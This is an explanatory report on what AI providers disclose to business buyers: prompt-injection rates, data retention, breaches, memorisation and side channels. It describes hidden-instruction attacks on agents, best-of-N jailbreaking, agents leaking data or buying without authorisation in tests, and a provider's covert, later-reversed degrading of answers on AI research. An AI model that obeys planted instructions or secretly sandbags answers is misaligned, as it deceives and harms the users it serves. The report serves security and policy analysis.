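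OpenAI's own tests also show a larger improvement than the outside benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, hidden instructions succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The rate for Astra was 0.21 per cent, about eighteen times lower. In Gray Swan's benchmark, the rate fell from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent, roughly a threefold improvement. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and then uses GPT-Red in its internal tests. The two tests also count success differently, so the gap does not prove that the internal result is inflated.

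OpenAI adds that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models. A company that pinned GPT-5.6 Sol at launch therefore can't be sure that the 27.0 per cent figure applies to the version it uses. OpenAI has also dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models score near the maximum. This is reasonable, but it makes long-term progress harder to track.

Gray Swan is an outside tester with close ties to the companies it tests. The paper by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) on Gray Swan's competition has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. One of its senior authors, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties don't mean that the results are wrong, and the involvement of several rivals probably makes favouritism harder, but buyers should not treat the results as an independent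 audit. Accounting firms also take money from the companies they audit, but professional rules limit their other ties to those companies.

Providers could keep their own tests and still report the results in a common format. Each result would need:

- the exact snapshot and its settings
- the type of task and what counted as a successful attack
- whether the attacker used fixed attacks or adapted them, and whether it had practised on the test scenarios
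- the success rate for one attempt and for several, and the share of scenarios with at least one success
- the rate with and without each safeguard, and which safeguards API customers get
- how often another model answered
- who ran the test and who paid for it

Anthropic already publishes most of this. The settings belong on the list because Gray Swan mislabelled them in earlier tests of Claude. Runs it labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning, which Anthropic's API had begun to turn on by default. If a specialist security firm can miss a changed default, so can a ten-person company. The dated list of corrections at the top of OpenAI's card is also worth copying.

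### Products built on the models

A system card describes how a model performed in the provider's tests, but a law firm that buys an AI agent is buying a product with its own instructions, tools and access to files. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent AI agents and found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had a system card written for the agent itself. The index relies largely on public information, so some developers may tell their customers more in private.

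Because most of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, a developer may feel entitled to send buyers the provider's card, which can't cover tools that the developer added. One of OpenAI's tests shows how much the surrounding instructions can matter. Models did simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and OpenAI counted bad outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bad outcome in 18.8 per cent of cases, and in 8.0 per cent when it had a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation.

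The same policy helped Astra much less, reducing bad outcomes from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. Even with it, Astra leaked data in 4.5 per cent of the relevant tests. OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, so these are not rates for everyday work. But they show that an assistant can send a contract to the wrong person without any attacker. A company that builds its own agent may have to write its own confirmation policy.

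### Reporting flaws that affect several providers

Many providers run bug bounties, which pay researchers who report flaws. These schemes began with ordinary software faults and often treated the model's behaviour separately. When OpenAI launched its bounty in April 2023, it excluded problems with what the model wrote. In August 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to look for general ways around its safeguards, offering up to $15,000 for each one found. Google's AI bounty of October 2025 covered hidden instructions that make a product take a harmful action, but excluded attempts to make a model produce forbidden text.

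Researchers report flaws to the provider through a bounty program, but downstream developers may never hear about them. Even the provider and the researcher may disagree about what happened. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic reviewed a researcher's claim to have defeated the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and concluded that some of the examples had not come from Fable 5. It said the rest contained only general information that was already public. A report that included the model name and request number from the API would have made it easier to settle which model produced the examples.

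*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report that gives the system's version, when the flaw occurred and the steps to reproduce it. Providers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company that might be affected.

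Such a centre would be useful because attacks often work on more than one model. Gray Swan chose attacks for its benchmark partly because they had succeeded against several targets. Anthropic built its browser attacks by testing Claude Opus 4.7, and they still worked against newer Claude models running without safeguards. Fortune reports that Brave, a browser company, first disclosed a flaw in a rival's AI browser and later warned that all such browsers were vulnerable to similar attacks. A researcher who reports such a flaw to only one provider may leave the other providers' customers exposed.

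Conventional software has a routine for handling security flaws. A coordinator contacts the affected companies privately, they prepare a fix, and a public identification number lets everyone refer to the same flaw. AI providers would find this routine harder to follow, because they may have to retrain a model or add a filter, and a reworded attack may still get through. The contract-review company wouldn't need the details of the attack, which could help others use it. If the provider warned that hidden text in a certain file type had become more dangerous, the company could block those files until the provider had a fix.

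### What OpenAI disclosed about two breaches

Some breaches begin at a subcontractor. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how people used the website for its API customers. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had entered part of its systems and copied data. Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November shared the affected dataset. OpenAI announced the breach the next day and began to notify the affected organisations and users directly.

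The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser and operating system details, and account IDs. OpenAI said the data did not include prompts, answers, passwords, API keys or payment details. It stopped using Mixpanel, warned customers about fraudulent emails and said they did not need to change their passwords or keys. The advice was useful for a small company, but it came 17 days after Mixpanel found the intrusion. In that time, an attacker could have written to the contract-review company's staff, posing as OpenAI and asking for an API key.

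Most of the delay came before OpenAI had the dataset, and OpenAI moved quickly once it did. A deadline that starts only when the provider knows which customers are affected would therefore have changed little. Customers would have benefited more from a short preliminary warning that a subcontractor holding their staff's contact details was investigating a breach. Such a warning can be wrong, but an extra week of caution about emails is a small burden.

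OpenAI did not tell customers about an earlier intrusion. In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an employee forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public because no information about customers or partners had been stolen, and they did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

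Data protection duties would not have changed this decision if no personal data was involved. It is hard to say what the contract-review company would have done with the news, since its files and keys were safe. A large client choosing between providers had more reason to care, because the intrusion was evidence about the controls that a security audit is meant to test. Business customers learned of the intrusion from a newspaper more than a year later. A confidential notice explaining the cause and the repairs would have given them evidence about those controls without publishing details for other attackers.

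### Whether the assistant may open email attachments

Suppose the law firm asks for the assistant to review contracts as soon as they arrive by email. An associate now chooses each file, but after this change anyone who knows the firm's email address could send text to the model. Anthropic gives a similar example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward a month of internal messages. It warns that any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed.

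| What the assistant may do | What a hidden instruction could cause | What the company needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Review a file that an associate uploads | A misleading review | How often hidden text changes the model's judgement |
| Open attachments and read only those files | Misleading reviews, possibly of many files | The same, over repeated attempts |
| Open attachments, search the firm's library and send email | Confidential documents leave the firm | How often attackers can misuse tools, with only the safeguards that API customers get |

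The published results are most useful for the last row. Within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's fixed attacks never succeeded against Fable 5.1 in tasks that used ordinary software tools, while their success rate against Astra across all types of task was 8.5 per cent. The company might prefer Fable 5.1 on this evidence, but a determined opponent in a lawsuit could try other attacks. TechRepublic points out that such percentages measure attacks in a test environment, not the probability of a real breach. That probability also depends on how many people try, which no provider can know.

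The benchmark is less useful for the first two rows, because it measures harmful actions such as theft and deletion. If the other side's lawyers hide an instruction in a contract to call every clause standard, the assistant gives the associate a bad review of the contract but takes no such action. The company would have to measure this risk itself by planting instructions in old contracts.

On this evidence, the company could let the assistant open attachments but not send email, and give it access only to the files for the relevant matter. A lawyer would have to approve anything before it left the firm. Because attackers succeed more often with repeated attempts, the company could also block a sender after the first suspicious file. It could relax these limits if the provider confirmed that its probes cover API requests and if it published results for those requests. If the provider announced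 a new flaw in how its model reads PDFs, the company could turn off automatic opening that afternoon and ask associates to upload files by hand.

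## What buyers need to know about stored data, training and leakage

Even if nobody attacks the contract-review assistant, copies of a client's contract may remain on machines that neither the law firm nor the ten-person company can inspect. Tests of a model's answers cannot reveal these copies, so testing is a worse substitute for disclosure when the concern is privacy than when it is quality or security.

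### The path of one contract

Suppose an associate uploads a supply agreement that contains the client's prices and the names of two managers. The ten-person company, the provider and any cloud host between them may each keep a copy.

| Step | What the law firm needs to know | Can it tell from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Who keeps the text, where and for how long | No |
| Abuse monitoring | Whether a filter's alert extends storage | No |
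| Human review | Who may read the text, and who employs them | Only if the provider or host shares its access log |
| Caching | What stays in temporary storage, and whether customers share it | Partly, from response times |
| Training | Whether the provider trains on the text | Rarely |
| Subcontractors | Which other companies receive the text | No |
| Deletion | When it happens, and what can delay it | No |

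Anthropic and OpenAI normally keep API text for 30 days. Google Cloud logs prompts to its generative AI services when an automated filter detects suspicious activity. It can keep those prompts for 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default, and others can ask to opt out. Two companies that use the same model may therefore give their clients different answers about whether prompts are logged.

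Even zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and answers after responding, has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it keeps documents uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them. If the contract-review company used the Files API to avoid sending the same agreement twice, the agreement would stay on Anthropic's servers despite the zero-retention terms. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a similar exception for the Deep Research agent, which stores prompts and search results for seven days. Customers can delete a session early but cannot turn the storage off.

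Human review is slightly easier to check. According to *Using Claude for Legal Work*, Anthropic's reviewers can reach only text that an automated system has flagged, and some customers can retrieve a log of every time a person read their data. That is more than most buyers get, although Anthropic itself supplies the log. Customers can also hold the encryption keys for stored text, but this does not stop the safety review.

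Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains its models on business customers' text by default. The law firm should still ask whether the contract-review company has changed that default, and what "training" covers. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, told its clients that Anthropic may use reviewers' verdicts on flagged text to improve its safety systems, though not to train Claude.

These details can have legal consequences for a law firm. Anthropic cites *Morgan v. V2X*, in which a federal court in Colorado approved wording for an order that lets the parties upload confidential material to an AI tool only if the contract bars the provider from training on the material, and from keeping or disclosing it beyond what the service requires. A firm under such an order would have to decide whether 30 days of storage for safety monitoring counts as part of the service.

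### Anthropic's retention rule of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and began requiring that all prompts to these models, and all their answers, be stored for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that this requirement overrode the zero data retention agreements some customers had negotiated. Older models kept their existing terms.

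Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the safety reason for retaining data, which is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. A filter that examines each request and then discards it could miss this pattern, or an espionage campaign made up of harmless-looking steps. This is a good argument for keeping the text somewhere for a while, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has to be the one to keep it.

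Amazon's customers noticed the change most. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) points out that prompts and answers had stayed inside AWS for every earlier model on Bedrock. To use Fable 5, customers had to let AWS share their text with Anthropic and agree that it could be stored for 30 days and reviewed by people.

AWS and Anthropic also described the arrangement differently. AWS warned that customers' data would leave its "data and security boundary", according to the security research firm Securosis, whereas Anthropic stated on its help page that data retained through Bedrock stayed in AWS. Securosis thought both could be true if Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read the text where it was stored. Customers could not determine by testing whether this was the case.

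Securosis also objected that AWS had given customers no warning. One command could change the setting for a whole account, and AWS had not explained how customers would learn if a model they already used changed its retention policy. Companies now had to treat Anthropic as a new subcontractor with access to their data, which meant amending contracts and updating the subcontractor lists they give clients. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the terms.

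Anthropic disclosed the rule, the reason for it and its main exceptions, which is more than providers usually disclose when they change a filter. Customers with zero data retention also had to turn storage on before they could use the new models, so no existing product suddenly began storing text. But customers lacked time to prepare and a consistent account of who held their data.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

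Less than three months later, Anthropic announced a way to monitor traffic without keeping it. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, many in regulated industries. These customers said that adding a company that stores data meant notifying all their own customers and updating contracts. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, so they wanted their own staff to review any alerts.

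The system opened as a public beta on 23 November 2026. It works in four steps:

1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
2. Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for patterns such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or signs of stolen credentials.
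3. When they find one, they create a "Safety Case", which, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, contains no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security team reads the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic, as Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, explains.

Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers pay for storage. On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring. OpenAI is testing a similar idea, Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that it would send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text.

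This design suits a bank that uses Claude internally better than it suits the law firm. The "customer" that stores the contract and reviews alerts would probably be the ten-person company, since it holds the account. The company would then keep a copy it might not have kept before, and one of its engineers might have to read a privileged document. The law firm should ask who reviews alerts and how long the company keeps the copy. It should also ask which options the company has turned on, because customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate choices.

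### The rule in December 2026

Data sent to Anthropic's most capable models is still stored by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies this default to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and to the corresponding Mythos models. Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the list, so a company with a zero-retention agreement can use that model on its existing terms. Where a contract goes when a company sends it to a Fable model depends on the route.

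| Route | Who stores the text by default | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | A small group of Anthropic reviewers, if a system flags it |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS staff |
| Google Cloud | Google | Google staff, if a system flags it; Anthropic's access is unclear |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic's policies apply, since it runs the model | Anthropic reviewers, if a system flags it |

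The Google entry is unclear because the companies' documents conflict. Google requires customers of Fable 5 to enable data sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic states that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Foundry can also confuse buyers, because switching models within one Azure account could change who handles their clients' text. Microsoft names Anthropic as the data processor for Claude, and according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, zero-retention guarantees for OpenAI's models on Azure do not cover Claude.

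Even the storage period is less certain than "30 days" suggests. On its current page, Anthropic promises to keep the text for "at least 30 days" and then delete it, unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires longer. AWS promises "up to 30 days". Based on Anthropic's wording, the contract-review company could not safely tell the law firm that every copy will be deleted by day 30.

Eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for now, while they move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. But Anthropic offers this option for a customer's "own internal business applications", and the contract-review assistant is a product for other firms. Anthropic says companies with certain products may extend the option to their business customers under terms agreed with Anthropic. The ten-person company would need such terms and might not qualify.

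### A retention rule that software can read

Bedrock lets customers check part of this automatically. Each model's `allowed_modes` field lists the retention settings under which a customer may use the model. The settings run from `none` (zero data retention) through `default` and `aws_review` to `provider_data_share`. If a customer's setting is stricter than the model permits, Bedrock rejects the request.

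In June, AWS's *Data retention* listed `provider_data_share` as the only permitted setting for Fable 5. The current version adds `aws_review`, which allows AWS staff to read the text but does not share it with Anthropic. The contract-review company's software could check this field every night and alert someone if it changed. The company could also set its account to `none` and use an access policy to stop any employee from changing the setting. If someone then tried to switch the assistant to Fable 5 without special approval, the request would fail before any contract reached the model.

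The field gives a small company a usable warning without revealing anything that would help an attacker. But it describes AWS's policy without proving that AWS follows it, and the meaning of a setting can change while its name stays the same. In June, `provider_data_share` allowed Anthropic to receive customers' text. AWS now calls that setting "legacy" and says it does not share content with model providers under any setting.

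AWS's description of the older Claude Opus 4.8 also changed. The June page listed `default` as the model's strictest setting and stated that AWS retained the data. The current page also lists `none` as an allowed setting and states that AWS does not retain the data. Yet both versions state that nothing changed for models older than Fable 5. The June page may have contained a mistake. A dated history of the field and its definitions would let customers find out.

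### The court order against OpenAI

No provider can guarantee that it will delete data, because a court can order it to keep the data. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs that it would normally have deleted, including those in chats that users had deleted.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero data retention, for whom OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. If the contract-review company had used the API without zero data retention, agreements it reviewed that summer would have stayed on OpenAI's servers well beyond the usual 30 days.

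OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required it to keep the data it had already set aside, except where the requests came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving outputs from accounts linked to dozens of news websites that the publishers named.

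OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the preserved data, and that it would not give the data to the publishers at that time. But it could not guarantee how the litigation would end, and its customers had no part in the case. Customers were protected when no text was stored, so lawyers had reason to worry when Anthropic began requiring storage a year later. Storing the text in the customer's own account removes one copy from the provider's reach, but a court could still order the customer to preserve it.

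OpenAI published its explanation on 5 June, after asking the court to reconsider. By then, its servers still held contracts that it would normally have deleted in late May. Unless the court forbade it, a provider could tell business customers about such an order within a day or two, so that they could correct their own promises or stop sending sensitive text.

### What a model can remember

A provider that trained on the supply agreement might be unable to delete it completely, because models can memorise parts of their training text and repeat them later. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it sometimes stopped and produced other text, including people's contact details. The researchers spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct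 passages that matched text on the web.

Newer models can also reproduce long passages. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 77 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro without bypassing its safeguards. A famous novel probably appears many times in the training data, and repetition makes memorisation much more likely. A private contract that appeared only once would be far harder to extract, but these studies do not show that it would be impossible.

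Researchers can measure this with a "canary", an invented secret that they add to the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues described the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). They rank all the possible secrets by how likely the trained model finds each one, then calculate the canary's exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(the canary's rank)

If the canary is a six-digit code, an exposure of about 20 means the model ranks it as the most likely of a million possible codes, which is strong evidence of memorisation, while an exposure of 1 means it ranks 500,000th, about what chance would produce. A customer could hide such a code in its own contracts, but closed APIs rarely reveal the probabilities needed to rank every possibility. The provider could have trained on the contract even if the code never appeared in an answer.

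The provider can do much better. It could insert canaries during training, then report their exposure and how many times each one appeared. It could also report whether it removes duplicate passages and how much text its own testers extracted with a given number of queries. These results would be most useful to customers whose data the provider trains on, while other customers mainly need a reliable promise that their data is not used for training.

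### Shared caches and encrypted traffic

Text can also leak while the provider is processing it. Many providers use prompt caching, which saves the calculations for the beginning of a prompt so that later prompts with the same beginning take less time. If different customers share the cache, an attacker can guess how another customer's prompt begins, send that text and time the response. An unusually fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent the same words.

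Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured these delays in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They found caches shared among all users at seven API providers, including OpenAI, and several providers made changes after the researchers reported the problem. An attacker would find it hard to reconstruct a whole supply agreement this way, but easier to confirm a guess, for example about which of 50 companies appears in the first line of a standard contract.

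Caching is one of the few privacy practices that a customer can partly test. The contract-review company could send a long random passage from one account, send it again from a second account and check whether the second response arrives faster than responses to new passages. It would need many trials, because response times also vary for other reasons. A provider could make such tests unnecessary by stating who shares each cache and how long entries last.

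An outsider who can watch network traffic may learn the subject of a chatbot conversation without access to the service. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as they produce it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft trained software to recognise conversations about a chosen subject from these patterns, and tested it on 28 models. For many of the models, the software could find 5 to 20 per cent of conversations about money laundering without a false alarm, even when only one conversation in 10,000 concerned that subject.

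The method reveals the subject of a conversation but not the wording of a contract. The subject alone could matter to a law firm whose client has not announced that it is under investigation. Providers can add random padding to each piece of a streamed answer or send several pieces together, and some adopted such defences after the researchers contacted them. The contract-review company needs to know whether a defence is on for the API and host it uses. It could also avoid much of the problem by waiting for the complete answer instead of streaming it.

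### Duties under the GDPR

European law already requires firms to share some of this information with each other. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law firm would normally be the controller of the managers' names in the supply agreement, and the ten-person company would be its processor. The host or provider would be a further processor, unless it used the text for its own purposes.

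Article 28 requires a contract between each company and the one that processes data for it. A processor may act only on documented instructions, must protect the data, and must delete or return it when the service ends. It must also give the controller the information needed to check its compliance. If it hires another processor, it must pass on the same data protection duties and remains liable to the controller for that company's failures. The ten-person company must therefore answer the law firm even if it has had no answer from the provider.

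The company also needs the law firm's written permission to use other processors. If the permission is general, the company must tell the firm about any addition or replacement so that the firm can object. This rule probably applied in June 2026 when a company on Bedrock agreed to let Anthropic receive its text, because Anthropic became a new recipient. For a company that already used Anthropic's own API, moving to Fable 5 lengthened storage but added no processor. The rule on new processors alone would therefore not have required notice to the law firm, although the contract's terms on storage might have.

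Article 33 requires a processor to notify the controller of a breach "without undue delay" after learning of it. The controller then generally has 72 hours to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The processor has no fixed deadline, so delays can add up along the chain. If a host, a provider and the ten-person company each took two days to pass on the news, the law firm would learn of the breach six days after the host did.

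In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in *Opinion 28/2024* that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, either directly or through queries, is insignificant, and authorities should judge this case by case. To do so, they would need evidence like the extraction studies and canary tests.

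The opinion also says that firms deploying a model someone else developed should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully, for example by considering where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a violation. But it gives no new right to see a provider's training records, so in practice a ten-person company has to rely on whatever the provider publishes.

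The GDPR is also limited for commercial clients because it protects the managers' names but not the price of steel in the supply agreement, which may be what the client most wants to keep secret. To protect the price, the law firm depends on confidentiality clauses and professional duties, unless AI-specific legislation requires more.

### When a change upstream breaks a promise downstream

Harvey shows how a downstream firm can promptly tell its clients about a change in data terms. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, Harvey's *Extended AI Features* (2026) told clients that the model did not offer zero data retention, allowed human review and stored data in the United States. Harvey made the model optional and let each client's administrators control access to it. Harvey based much of this notice on Anthropic's documentation, and could not have written it if Anthropic had kept the terms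 private.

A promise can also become false without any change to the product. Suppose the contract-review company uses Fable 5.1 through Bedrock, with approval for temporary zero data retention, and has told the law firm that no AI supplier stores the firm's documents. The European cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that arrangement ends on 31 December 2026. From 1 January, AWS will keep all the company's Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, unless the company has moved to customer-held storage or AWS extends the date.

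The assistant would give the same answers under the same model name on both days, and every regression test would pass. If the company had chosen the `none` setting, Bedrock should start rejecting its requests, and the company would discover the problem at once. If it had chosen `aws_review` to get access to the model earlier, its requests would still go through and AWS would begin storing contracts.

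The company can avoid this if it learns the date early enough. Its agreement with the law firm might require it to give 30 days' notice before any new party stores documents. If the provider or host gave the company only 14 days' notice, it would have to break that agreement, or else suspend the assistant or switch models for the remaining 16 days. A short notice would be enough if it gave the date, the models and hosts affected, who will store the text and for how long, who may read it, and how to refuse.

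## What disclosure gives attackers and competitors

Almost anyone can become a customer of a hosted model, so whatever a provider tells its customers may also reach attackers and rivals. This gives providers a strong reason to keep the workings of a filter secret, but hardly any reason to withhold the date of an update or how long they store a contract.

### The case for secrecy

An attacker who knows exactly how a safeguard works can plan a way around it. Suppose a filter scores how dangerous each request is and blocks any that score above 0.8. An attacker with the scoring rule and the threshold could try thousands of wordings on their own computer and send the provider only one that will pass. The provider would never see the failed attempts that might have exposed the attack.

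A visible refusal helps even an attacker who doesn't know what the filter blocks. If one wording in 50 gets past the filter, the attacker can expect to succeed after about 50 attempts and will know at once which one worked. If the provider instead weakens answers without saying so, the attacker has to test each one. For advice on training a large language model, testing could take days of expensive computing.

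Providers can reasonably use this argument to withhold a filter's rules, the wordings that currently get past it, and the gaps in their monitoring. They can't use it to conceal that the filter exists, since users learn that from the first refusal. The argument is also weak for retention periods. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their normal storage periods, even though an attacker could in theory spread a campaign over more than 30 days to outlast the provider's logs.

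Competitors can copy a model by training their own on its answers, and they learn more from each answer if the provider also discloses the model's full reasoning or the probabilities behind each word. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that used such probabilities to recover one layer of weights from hosted models. Customers want the same probabilities because they can use them to check a service for changes every hour for about 14 cents a year. A provider could return them only for one fixed test prompt, which would be of little use for copying the model, but a dishonest provider could then send that prompt to a different model.

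Rivals gain far less from learning that a provider replaced a model on 14 September, or that an alias now refers to a particular snapshot. A determined rival can often detect the change with tests that cost a few dollars. Withholding the date mainly keeps it from small customers who don't run such tests.

Trade secrets also help to pay for development. If rivals could read how a company chose its training data or cut the cost of serving its model, they would get the benefit without the expense, and companies might invest less. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) note in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that industry has long made the same argument against openness in computer security. The argument is strong for training methods and serving software but weak for a retirement date or a list of subcontractors, which customers need and rivals cannot use to build a model.

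Providers have published technical details to explain failures. OpenAI revealed that it had added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training, and Anthropic described the number formats used on its servers. These disclosures show that a provider can explain a failure without giving away how to build the model. They don't show that every such detail is harmless, because both companies chose what to reveal. Sharing a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement generally preserves its legal protection, so trade secrecy is a much stronger argument against publishing details than against giving them to an auditor.

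### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried a secret safeguard in June 2026 and abandoned it within two days. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, had filters that screened requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When a filter triggered in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. The secret safeguard applied to requests about building the most advanced language models. Fable 5 would still answer them, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user.

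Anthropic disclosed the limits on page 13 of a 319-page system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Willison (2026) preserved the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The limits applied to subjects such as training infrastructure and AI chip design. Anthropic's methods included changing the user's prompt, using "steering vectors" to push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, and training a small set of weights to alter the model's behaviour. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

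The limits could have been serious for the organisations concerned, even though that estimate is small. If all the affected requests came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and those organisations each sent an average number of requests, Anthropic would have weakened 30 per cent of the answers they received. The share would have been lower if they were unusually heavy users, as AI research groups may well be.

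Anthropic gave a safety reason for the limits in the original passage, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. It worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards, though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to stop those most willing to break the terms. Understanding AI suspected that Anthropic mainly had rivals in mind, especially in China. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a limit protects the public or the company's market share.

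Reactions came within hours, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else.

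Howard's objection applies to any limit on AI research, whether or not users can see it. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusal. A disclosure rule cannot settle whether such limits should exist, but it can ensure that customers know when one has affected their work.

Anthropic soon apologised and made the limits visible. Its explanation, in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), clearly states the case for secrecy. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so the company needs time to make it robust. It can target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false alarms. Anthropic had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, but concluded that hiding the safeguards "was the wrong tradeoff".

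The reasoning about narrowness is plausible. If attackers can search for the edge of a filter, the provider has to block a wide margin around the forbidden subject, which also catches harmless requests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while the company refined the new filters. But a customer who sees a false alarm can reword the request or try another model. A customer who gets a weakened answer may blame their own work, and won't complain about a filter they don't know has triggered. Anthropic would therefore have struggled to learn whether false alarms were as rare as it believed.

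Anthropic's own evidence suggests that a visible safeguard can be robust. Its cybersecurity filters for Fable 5 were visible from the first day, and after internal and external testing, Anthropic judged them extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. But it had spent months improving them, so this doesn't refute its claim that a hidden safeguard would be quicker to release.

The contract-review company would rarely have run into the hidden limits. But if a client bought AI chips under a supply agreement with a long technical annex on their design, a filter might have mistaken the review for a request to help design a chip. Under the original policy, the associate might then have received a poor review that looked like any other. Under the revised policy, the API would block the request and return a reason, and the company could send the contract to another model.

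Anthropic had disclosed the policy but planned to give no notice when it applied the limits to a request. Customers need both disclosure and notice, because they can learn from a system card that their requests might be limited, but they need a notice with the answer to know when that has happened.

Publishing the passage also let outsiders object, and their objections led Anthropic to change course. Other providers might conclude that leaving the passage out would have avoided the trouble. A duty to disclose would prevent them from omitting such information, as they can when disclosure is purely voluntary.

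Anthropic recorded the revision in the card's changelog, which is good practice. But it didn't mention there that the earlier limits were hidden, and the safeguards section no longer contains the original estimates. Anyone who wants to compare the two policies has to rely on people who copied the old text. A provider could solve this by keeping each dated version of a card online.

### Testers who could not tell which model had answered

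Even the visible safeguards caused trouble for professional testers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how several of them tried to measure Fable 5. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered any request that a filter had flagged, but the program recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Through the API, a flagged request returned a refusal, and testers had to choose whether to count the refusal as a failure or send the request to Opus 4.8.

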